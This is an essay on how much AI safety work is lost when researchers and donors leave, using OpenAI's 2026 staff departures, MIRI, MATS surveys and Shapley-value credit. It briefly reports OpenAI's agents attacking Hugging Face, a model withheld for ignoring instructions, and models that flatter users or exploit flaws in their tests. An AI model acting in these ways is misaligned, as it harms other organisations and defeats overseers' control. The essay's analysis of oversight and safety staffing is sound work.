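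How much safety work the field loses depends on where the leavers go. Suppose each of 14 leavers had produced 100 units of safety work a year and OpenAI replaced none of them. OpenAI loses 1,400 units a year. If eight of the leavers produce just as much at other safety organisations, in jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field loses 600. If four of those eight jobs would otherwise have gone to newcomers producing 60 units each, the field also loses the newcomers' 240 units, for a total of 840. Nobody has published where all 14 went, so the real figure could be well above or below this.

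Even a correct total for the field would not show where the work happens. A researcher at Anthropic can study alignment in general, but can't examine OpenAI's unreleased models or object in its launch meetings. People who mainly worry about what OpenAI will build should care more about OpenAI's loss of safety researchers than about the field's.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's later safety teams didn't last long either. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave the leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist. Mission Alignment mostly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, although The Next Web describes it as Superalignment's successor. OpenAI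 therefore probably lost little technical research by disbanding it.

A larger change came in July, when Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems. His work included aligning models and testing them for dangerous abilities. OpenAI put both its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems while it looked for a permanent successor. In August an OpenAI spokesperson called Jain the head of safety, and the company does not appear to have announced anyone else since.

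OpenAI filled the position almost immediately by appointing Jain from inside the company, though someone else then had to take over Jain's previous work. The position may also have lost some authority when the safety team was merged into research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product.

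Two months later OpenAI cancelled the release of a model that had frequently ignored instructions, so the merged organisation could still hold a product back. But OpenAI's own agents had by then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and outsiders were watching closely. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how much authority safety staff would have in a year with no such attack and less scrutiny.

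On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom had recently posted about the dangers of AI. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that advanced models can still be monitored, and that the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

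OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers' letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, doesn't specify the breach. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the reasons given to the three were weak and probably a pretext. He also mentions later Wall Street Journal reporting that traces the dismissals to a leak investigation, but outsiders can't yet establish why the three were dismissed.

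OpenAI will probably refill the posts if it objected only to how the three handled information, but it may leave them empty if it disliked the work. Either way, their colleagues may become more careful about whom they talk to, which is what the three said they feared. If 100 colleagues each got 3 per cent less done as a result, OpenAI would lose the equivalent of another three researchers, even if it refilled the posts.

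David Robinson also resigned in early October, and his departure is easier to follow because his work was public. He had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, the reports it publishes on a model's risks and safety tests. He had been at the company for three and a half years and had written the reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he blamed a culture of launching products quickly and trusting that the company can fix problems as they arise. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, Mint reported.

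OpenAI kept publishing safety reports after Robinson left. Its *Safety* page lists a system card addendum dated 26 October, about three weeks after his essay, so somebody was evidently doing at least part of his job. But he may have prepared some of the material himself, and readers can't tell whether he would have insisted on including something that his successors left out.

OpenAI has also brought in outsiders. In September it appointed Paul Christiano to its nonprofit board (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*). Christiano said that week that he didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four independent organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". These assessors could take over some of the checking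 that departed employees used to do, and might find it easier to criticise OpenAI because it doesn't employ them.

Their access is much narrower than an employee's, though. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). With these limits, assessors can check the company's claims but are less likely to discover a problem that nobody has mentioned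 to them.

### Measuring replacement

OpenAI's statements describe its safety work and the resources it says it invests, but they don't give the number of people doing the work. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate an offset share for any of these departures.

| Measure | What it would show | How it can mislead | What is public for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Whether the company refilled the posts | The company can relabel existing staff | Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate, but no official series |
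| Publications | Whether the work continues | Papers appear months after the research, and some work stays secret | Titles, dates and most texts |
| Computing budget | Whether staff can run their experiments | A promised budget may never arrive | The 20 per cent pledge, but not actual use |
| Tenure | How much experience remains | A long-serving head may have little authority | Senior appointments and exits, but few junior ones |

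How long a replacement stays is probably the most neglected of these. Aleksander Madry was head of preparedness at OpenAI until July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over but moved to other work about eight months later, and OpenAI then split the job among several teams. Dylan Scandinaro filled the restored post in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder. Within six months, OpenAI denied a report that it had disbanded Scandinaro's team.

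If a new head needs six months to learn the job and leaves after eight, the company gets two months of experienced leadership, although the post was filled for all eight. Frequent turnover can therefore lower the offset share even when the company always finds a good successor.

Safety headcounts also depend on whom a company counts as safety staff. In 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, equal to about a quarter of the roughly 600 people who did technical work at AI safety organisations in 2025. If Anthropic counted all 150 as safety staff, it could appear to have replaced its departed alignment researchers many times over.

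Replacements who come from product work still matter. An engineer who protects a model from theft reduces a real danger, and moving someone from product work takes nobody away from other safety work. A good product engineer might offset 80 per cent of the work lost when a security engineer leaves, but only 10 per cent when the leader of an alignment project leaves.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

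Publications are the easiest of these measures for outsiders to collect, but they are easy to misread, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) move away from agent foundations shows. This field studies in mathematical terms what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself, and MIRI was long its main home. In 2024, after its leaders had come to think that technical research was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, MIRI made policy and public communication its priority, and its agent foundations researchers left.

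MIRI didn't want to refill these seats, so *p* was close to zero at the institute. The research was easier to preserve because it needs no access to a company's models, and some of the researchers continued it independently. But they needed an income, and the field's largest funder had stopped supporting groups linked to the rationalist community, where much of the interest in agent foundations comes from.

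Agent foundations made up 17.6 per cent of AI safety papers in 2020 and 0.6 per cent in 2025. It is tempting to conclude that the subject has almost disappeared. But a share can fall because its numerator shrinks or because everything else grows. Suppose the field published 100 safety papers in 2020, of which 17.6 on average were about agent foundations. The number in 2025 then depends on how much the whole field grew:

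| All safety papers in 2025 | Agent foundations papers (0.6%) | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | Down 66% |
| 2,933 | 17.6 | None |
| 5,000 | 30 | Up 70% |

The number of agent foundations papers would have stayed level only if the field's total output had grown about 29-fold, nearly doubling every year for five years. The full-time workforce grew far more slowly, less than tripling between 2022 and 2025. Academics and company engineers who aren't counted in that workforce also write papers, so output may have grown faster than staff. I think the number of agent foundations papers probably fell, but by much less than their share of the field's output did.

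Even if the number of papers really fell, the drop wouldn't measure how much research was lost because of MIRI's retreat. The two percentages don't show how much of the decline came before 2024, while the researchers were still at MIRI. MIRI had also kept much of its research private since 2018, and people in this subject often publish on forums that a count of papers may miss. Newcomers to AI safety have mostly chosen to experiment on language models, which would have lowered the subject's share of papers even if everyone at MIRI had stayed.

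Whether the loss matters depends on what the work was worth. If MIRI's leaders were right that the work couldn't succeed in time, *V* was small and so was the loss, regardless of the offset share. If they were wrong, a few people who know the subject's unsolved problems may be very hard to replace, because the many researchers joining the field are training for other work.

### The dispute over staying or leaving

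The exits from OpenAI renewed an argument over whether people who worry about AI should work at the companies building it. Those who favour staying say that if a cautious researcher leaves, someone less cautious will take the job. That replacement may be just as good at research but more willing to approve a risky launch, whereas the usual replaceability argument assumes that a replacement would do much the same work.

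Suppose a safety lead could persuade the company to delay three of every ten dangerous launches, and a successor could persuade it to delay only one. By staying, the lead gets two more of every ten delayed. People who stay also point out that a large company has many groups, so an employee who can't change its public policy may still get engineers to adopt a safer training method.

Departures can also change the views of those who remain. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends partly on what most people there think. If the most worried employees leave first, the others may become less worried without hearing any new argument. The company could then end up less cautious even if it fills every vacancy.

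Those who favour leaving reply that a safety researcher gives the company labour and credibility. The labour can be commercially valuable. As Goldman notes, people working on AGI safety developed some of the most effective ways of controlling today's language models, and a model that does what customers ask is a better product. The credibility helps the company convince regulators, customers and recruits that it takes the danger seriously. Some critics think a mass resignation of alignment researchers would alarm politicians more than any number of papers would.

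A company may be able to replace that credibility too. Much ordinary training work, such as stopping a model from flattering users or exploiting flaws in its tests, looks like alignment research to an outsider. If everyone worried about AGI resigned, the company could point to the engineers doing this work and say it still had a large safety team. Politicians might believe this, but prospective employees would be harder to convince. Wiblin argues that companies respond to criticism partly because they fear losing the people they need.

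Both sides assume that the successor would differ from the person who leaves. Staying makes the company safer only if the successor would be less cautious, and leaving reduces its credibility only if the successor would make it look less responsible. So a researcher deciding whether to leave needs to consider separately how replaceable their judgement and their reputation are. A little-known engineer who often catches dangerous mistakes has a good reason to stay, while a famous scientist whom managers praise in public but ignore in meetings has a better reason to leave.

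Some people try to avoid the choice by staying and speaking out. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. When someone in his position speaks this openly, it weakens the objection that staff who stay help to mislead the public.

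How safe it is for researchers to criticise their employer depends on the employer. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him about three weeks later. It denies any connection, but his colleagues may still think he was dismissed for what he wrote.

The right choice can also change with time. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had learned useful things at OpenAI and had probably made a positive difference there, but that he regretted not leaving sooner. An employee's influence may shrink as allies leave or managers change course, and by then shares and friendships may make it harder to leave. Someone who joins to have influence could decide in advance what would count as losing it.

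### Leaving in public

Researchers who publicly explain why they left may change what other people believe, in addition to withdrawing their work. Coxon is the clearest example because he wasn't a safety researcher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His departure took almost nothing from safety research, so nearly all its effect on the field must come from what he said and what he does next.

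Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Leike's resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about 1 million in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Leike's message as nearly identical to Coxon's. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

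Three similar messages drew very different audiences, so the message can't explain most of the difference. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support ways of slowing development. Polls showed large majorities against new data centres near people's homes. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) points out that OpenAI had also published a series of posts expressing worry the weekend before Coxon resigned. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says the ground had dried out by the time Coxon resigned.

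Luck may have mattered too. Lichtenberg cites research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because they see others expressing it. A cascade can start because a few popular accounts happen to share a post, and it can spread true claims as easily as false ones. So the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was more credible than Leike, or that the next person to resign will reach as many people.

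Hubinger and two other researchers still at Anthropic supported Coxon's account, which made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Some of the effect attributed to his resignation therefore came from colleagues who could speak with authority because they still worked there. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the attention in the following days, and nobody can tell how many of those calls would have come anyway.

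If the public was ready to listen, another event might soon have set off the same reaction. Robinson resigned less than a month later, and the three dismissals made news in the same week. If the chance of such an event was 50 per cent each month, the average wait would have been two months, so Coxon's counterfactual impact would have been to bring the reaction forward by about that much. At 10 per cent, it would have been about ten months. Either could be valuable if governments make important decisions in that time.

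So far there is more evidence of attention than of policy changes. Understanding AI wrote that the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess and that Congress was unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the new year. Leading companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House at the end of September, but after a summer of security incidents they might well have done so without Coxon.

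Public resignations may also lose their effect with repetition. Robinson opened his essay by admitting that leaving with a warning had become "something of a cliché". Many people learned from the first few resignations that insiders were frightened, and later ones mostly confirm it. If each resignation convinced a tenth of the people still unconvinced, the first would convince 10 people in every 100 and the tenth fewer than 4. Each departure also leaves one fewer worried insider who can resign later, when a warning might be more urgent.

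Views fell from Leike's post to Sharma's, then rose more than a hundredfold for Coxon's, so they don't show a steady decline. Public receptiveness seems to have mattered more than the number of earlier resignations. But views are a poor measure of persuasion, and three posts are too few to establish a trend.

A warning is more convincing when the person giving it has sacrificed something. Kokotajlo said he gave up a sum equal to at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth rather than sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, though, and people mocked him in November when he called them "blood money" but said he liked money. A few days later he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

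The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* reports that he now plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on safety research, although he thinks only political action can slow the companies down in time. If he keeps his promise and OpenAI goes public, his departure will give the field a donor, and possibly a worker, even though he had never worked on safety.

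## How to count the impact of staying, leaving or giving

Nobody can observe counterfactual impact directly, so organisations have mostly estimated it by asking the people involved. Those people may not know the answer, and they may have reasons to prefer a particular one.

### Asking participants

At the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked its 63 scholars to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". Twenty-four per cent said they would be doing independent alignment research without a mentor, 13 per cent said alignment research with a mentor, and 21 per cent said working at a technology company outside alignment. So up to 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor.

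These answers can be wrong in either direction. One scholar said they would probably have taken a research job at an AI company, but admitted that this might not have been realistic. Surveys of former participants are more likely to make a programme look better than it is, because people who did well are keener to reply. For this reason, MATS treats the results of its 2025 alumni survey as an upper bound.

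The question is also about losing the whole programme, whereas a departure removes one person. If one scholar dropped out, MATS would give the place to someone else. The answers therefore show how much MATS matters to the scholars, but are almost no help in estimating how much any one scholar matters to the field.

According to Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a job placement makes the field larger only if the person would not otherwise have got there and nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. If 60 per cent of placements met the first condition and 30 per cent met the second, and the two were unrelated, only 18 placements in 100 would add a researcher. Participants can provide evidence only about the first condition. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found that came close to addressing the second was 80,000 Hours, which noted that 15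 of its headhunting placements involved a candidate the employer wasn't otherwise considering.

### Asking employers

Employers know more about the second condition. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed 37 leaders, some of them at AI safety organisations, about hiring. It asked how much money would make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working "for you or anyone for the next 3 years". The median answer was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one, up from $1 million and $250,000 the year before. The answers varied widely. For senior hires, a tenth of respondents named $380,000 or less and a tenth named $20 million or more.

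80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) concluded that mistakes had probably inflated leaders' estimates. Most leaders seem to have answered within a couple of minutes. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than all the ways a team would adapt, and leaders may like to think their staff are exceptional. An organisation that raises money easily also has little use for more, so it would want a very large sum to give up a hire. If an extra dollar does a quarter as much good there as at another charity, a $3 million answer is equivalent to $750,000 given to the other charity.

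The words "or anyone" inflate the answers further, as a commenter suggested in the EA Forum discussion of that article. A researcher who resigns can usually do something useful elsewhere, but the question excludes that work, which sets *N* to zero in the formula net loss = V(1 − s) − N.

Other omissions make the figures too low. Leaders probably ignored the trouble they would cause another group by hiring its staff as replacements. They may also have forgotten that a junior hire can become a manager and help the organisation grow. The upward errors look larger, but nobody has measured either kind.

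High answers can still be reasonable, because staff take up managers' time. 80,000 Hours imagines three candidates who would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 of value a year, each needing $100,000 worth of supervision. Net of supervision, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. If the best one leaves and the second takes over, the replacement's share of the leaver's output (*q*) is 0.73 before subtracting supervision and 0.2 after. A replacement who is only modestly less able can therefore add much less net value.

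80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers either to create a new applicant or to give a sum of money to any organisations the employer names. The applicant would be better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire seemed to be. This question compares the hire with the runner-up and lets the employer send the money where it would be most useful.

The 2018 survey also asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of the 18 answers was $2.5 million. Because this person would be new to the community, the question comes closer to measuring what the field loses when a researcher leaves for good. But respondents seem to have disagreed about what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money, so their answers are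 hard to compare.

### Asking grantees

A funder can ask grantees what they would do without the grant. Published answers are scarce, and the nearest example is a survey in which MATS asked alumni about stipends. Of those surveyed, 35 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and the average alumnus would have accepted $2,160 a month. MATS and the charity that paid the stipends then cut them from $40 to $30 an hour ($4,800 a month), which freed enough money for about 18 more scholars.

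Both of the biases MATS identified make the stipend look less necessary than it was. The alumni already knew that the programme had been worth their time, and the survey couldn't reach people who had stayed away because the pay was too low. Funders should expect applicants for new grants to exaggerate the grant's effect, since few funders want to pay for work that would happen anyway. Satisfied grantees who are asked afterwards may well understate it.

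### Comparing people just above and below the cut

Programmes could follow up the applicants they narrowly rejected instead of relying on anyone's guess. The full version of this, a regression discontinuity design, compares people just above and just below a cutoff score, assuming they are otherwise much alike. That assumption seems reasonable here, because selectors can't rank similar candidates precisely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating barely moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

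None of the 17 talent programmes that Thomas-Walters audited has published such a comparison, or one with any other kind of control group. They have most of what they would need, because they reject most applicants, score them and keep their contact details, and anyone can look up online who works in AI safety 18 months later. The programmes would still need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the scores in research.

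If 35 of 50 people just above a programme's cutoff end up working in AI safety, compared with 25 of 50 just below it, the programme appears to raise the chance of working in the field by 20 percentage points. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 39 points, which is why Thomas-Walters recommends pooling several programmes.

Even a precise estimate could overstate the gain to the field. If there are only 60 jobs for these 100 people, each group would have got 30 jobs without the programme. The programme helped the first group win five jobs that would otherwise have gone to the second. This leaves a gap of ten jobs between the groups, but the programme has added no researchers to the field.

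The comparison can also miss effects. Rejected applicants may join another fellowship, which shrinks the gap and hides what fellowships achieve together. The comparison also covers only people near the cutoff. A commenter who works on the training programme ML4Good said that the programme exists mainly for its best three participants, whom this method never examines. In reply to a similar comment, Thomas-Walters said that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without help.

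Random selection among good applicants would give stronger evidence, but Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that mentors volunteer their time and won't accept fellows they didn't choose. He also thought weaker selection could be harmful if only a few years remain before AGI. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already turned down.

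### When individual impacts don't add up

Adding up correct estimates of individuals' counterfactual impact can give a misleading total. Suppose either of two donors would fund a project worth 100 if the other didn't. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 0, so the total is 0, although the project would not exist without at least one of them. If a project worth 100 instead needs one particular donor and one particular researcher, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, and the total is twice what the project is worth.

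Each figure is correct if one person withdraws and the other stays. If both withdraw, the loss is 100 in either case. So when several people leave a team, adding up their separate impacts understates the loss if they could have covered for each other, and overstates it if they all depended on each other.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, avoids this by dividing the total. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time in a random order. Each gets credit for what they add on joining, and their Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

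Shapley value of *i* = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [value with *i* and everyone before *i* − value with only those before *i*]

With the two interchangeable donors, whoever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. Each joins first in half of the possible orders, so each gets 50. With the donor and researcher who are both indispensable, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each again gets 50.

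Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should maximise this number instead of their counterfactual impact. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors who add the same amount get the same credit.
- Someone who never adds anything gets none.
- The credit for two separate projects is the sum of the credit for each.

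Sempere also thinks using Shapley values leads to better decisions. Suppose twenty people can either work together on one project worth 100, which needs all of them, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. If they go by counterfactual impact, each person gets credit for the full 100 by staying in the joint project, so they all stay and the total is 100. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only 5, so they leave to work alone and the total rises to 200.

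In hiring, the rule gives much of the credit to whoever created the job. If an organisation has a post worth 100 and three idle applicants who could do it equally well, each applicant's counterfactual impact is 0. The organisation adds 100 unless it happens to come first in the order, which happens a quarter of the time, so its Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. (Sempere also gives figures for seven applicants, 85.71 and 2.38, but these are correct for six. For seven they are 87.5 and 1.79.)

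The main objection is that a fair share of the credit doesn't show whether leaving would change the outcome. Suppose the indispensable researcher, whose Shapley value is 50, could do work worth 70 alone. Comparing 70 with 50 favours leaving, but leaving would destroy a project worth 100 to gain 70. One of the interchangeable donors also has a Shapley value of 50, and might have another use for the money worth 30. Comparing 50 with 30 favours staying, although leaving wouldn't harm the project and would add 30 elsewhere.

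The philosopher Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, had already rejected the idea that each person is responsible for a share of the total, and thought people should instead ask what difference their act makes. But he thought an act can also be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if none of them changes the result on its own. This helps with Sempere's twenty people, each of whom is right not to leave on their own. If they asked what would happen if they all left together, they could see that the total would rise by 100.

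Defenders of the Shapley value reply that the objection misapplies it. If the donor has already committed the money, the calculation should treat the money as fixed. The researcher is then the only contributor left, so the Shapley value is 100, the same as the counterfactual impact. Some add that large funders' decisions are rarely fixed, because the funders watch each other and adjust from year to year. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. That claim is too strong for someone who is deciding alone whether to resign and whose colleagues have mostly made their choices.

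The rule is more useful when people are still negotiating. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) applies it to a problem that GiveWell described in 2014. A donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should have $6 million that season, while the donor wanted it to have up to $8 million. If the donor announced the gift, GiveWell would recommend that other donors give SCI $1 million less, and SCI would end up with $6 million. If the donor kept quiet, SCI would get $7 million. Sempere's solution is to divide the gain from cooperating. On simple assumptions, half the donor's million would add to SCI's total and half would go to a charity GiveWell prefers. SCI would then get $6.5 million, which is more than if the donor announced the gift without such a deal, but still less than if the donor kept quiet.

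The Shapley value also depends on who counts as one contributor. If a donor and a research team are both indispensable, each gets half the credit. If the team counts as four indispensable researchers, the donor and each researcher get a fifth, even though the project hasn't changed. Sempere acknowledges this problem, and also notes that someone who only makes a necessary phone call can get as much credit as the person who does the work.

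Counterfactual impact is the right measure for a decision about one departure. Shared credit matters more when a fellowship, its funder and an employer each report the same researcher as a success, because a donor who adds up their reports would count that researcher three times.

### A junior researcher in a crowded programme

In the estimates below, the leaver's direct impact over two years is set at 100 units. The inputs are illustrative. The "low" and "high" columns give the input values that make the loss smallest and largest. The last column shows how the loss varies when one input changes and the others stay at their middle values.

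First, a junior researcher gives up a place in a programme with a waiting list and leaves the field, so *N* is zero. The offset share is *s* = *p*(*q* − *d*).

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Loss if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone takes the place (*p*) | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 17 to 32 |
| Replacement's output (*q*) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 10 to 48 |
| Loss where the replacement came from (*d*) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 15 to 34 |
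| **Net loss, all inputs together** | **2** | **19** | **68** | |

The quality of the next person matters most, because someone will almost certainly take the place. Knowing how good the people on the waiting list are is therefore more useful than knowing how many there are. A study of candidates who narrowly missed selection would help estimate their quality.

### A senior researcher who changes employer

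In the second case, a senior researcher moves from one safety organisation to another. If their output in the new post is *W* and that post's offset share is *s*ₙ, then *N* = *W*(1 − *s*ₙ).

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Loss if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of filling the old post (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −6 to 6 |
| Replacement's output (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −6 to 6 |
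| Loss where the replacement came from (*d*) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −6 to 6 |
| Output in the new post (*W*) | 120 | 100 | 70 | −16 to 25 |
| Offset share of the new post (*s*ₙ) | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 | −18 to 32 |
| **Net loss, all inputs together** | **−60** | **0** | **61** | |

With the middle inputs, the old post loses 82 units and the new one gains 82, so the net effect on the field is zero. The result here depends much more on who else could have filled the new post than on the vacancy left behind, which news coverage of such moves tends to focus on. The field gains 18 units if nobody else could have done the new job, and loses 32 if a strong candidate was waiting for it.

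### A donor who funded what others avoid

In the third case, a donor stops funding political campaigns that the largest funders can't or won't support and switches to a cause outside AI safety. Here *N* is zero and *s* = *f*(1 − *v*).

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Loss if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the money others replace (*f*) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 70 to 98 |
| Value of that money in its other use (*v*) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 76 to 97 |
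| **Net loss, all inputs together** | **52** | **85** | **99.5** | |

The fraction that others replace has the largest effect on the estimated loss, but the field loses more than half of the gift's value under every set of inputs. Further research on replacement would therefore change the estimate less than finding out how well the campaigns work. If the campaigns' true value could be anywhere from 50 to 200 units, the middle estimate of the loss ranges from about 43 to 170.

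### What delay adds

The tables assume that replacements start at once. If they don't, the offset share, *s*, shrinks in proportion to the time lost. A three-month gap before the junior researcher is replaced lowers *s* from 0.81 to 0.71 over two years and raises the middle estimate of the loss from 19 to 29. If other donors take 18 months to respond to the donor's exit, the loss rises from 85 to 96.

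Suppose the senior researcher produces nothing for the first six months in the new job, and either employer would need a year to find someone else. The old employer now has to wait a year, but the new one no longer does, so those two delays cancel out. The net loss is the researcher's six unproductive months, or 25 units. A move between two equally good posts is therefore slightly harmful unless the researcher does better work in the second.

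Late work may also be worth less than early work. In the 2018 survey, the median leader was indifferent between one good hire now and two in two years, which implies a discount rate of 41 per cent a year. The median rate for donations was 16 per cent. At 41 per cent, a replacement's work three years from now is worth about 36 per cent of the same work today, and at 16 per cent, about 64 per cent. 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about both figures. Some respondents placed little value on a second hire with the same skills, which would have pushed the hiring rate up.

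### Discounting both options alike

The most avoidable mistake is to account for replacement in one option but not the other. Suppose a researcher's job has a direct impact of 100 and an offset share of 0.8, so staying adds 20. Another safety organisation offers them a job with a direct impact of 60. If they compare 60 with 20, they will move. But if the new job has just as many good applicants, its offset share is also 0.8, so taking it adds only 12 and the field loses 8 units of impact.

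An employer trying to keep the researcher can make the opposite mistake by counting the full 100 for staying but only 12 for the new job. When the two offset shares are equal, comparing direct impacts (100 and 60) is enough to rank the jobs. Replacement changes the ranking only when one job is easier to fill than the other. If the new job's offset share were 0.2, taking it would add 48, compared with 20 for staying, and the researcher should go even though the new job's direct impact is lower.

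The rule also applies to people further along the chain. If someone resigns and their replacement leaves another safety job, then when they accept a new post, some other organisation keeps the person who would otherwise have taken it. Anyone who counts the first effect has to count the second, over the same number of years and for the same field.

Donors can make the same mistake. In the middle estimate above, the donor's gift to political campaigns adds 85 units. A well-known technical group might turn the same money into 110 units of direct impact. But if the largest funder would have given that group 90 per cent of the money anyway, and the funder's next-best use for the money is half as good, the offset share is 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.45. The gift to the technical group then adds only about 60 units, so the donor does more good by continuing to fund the campaigns.
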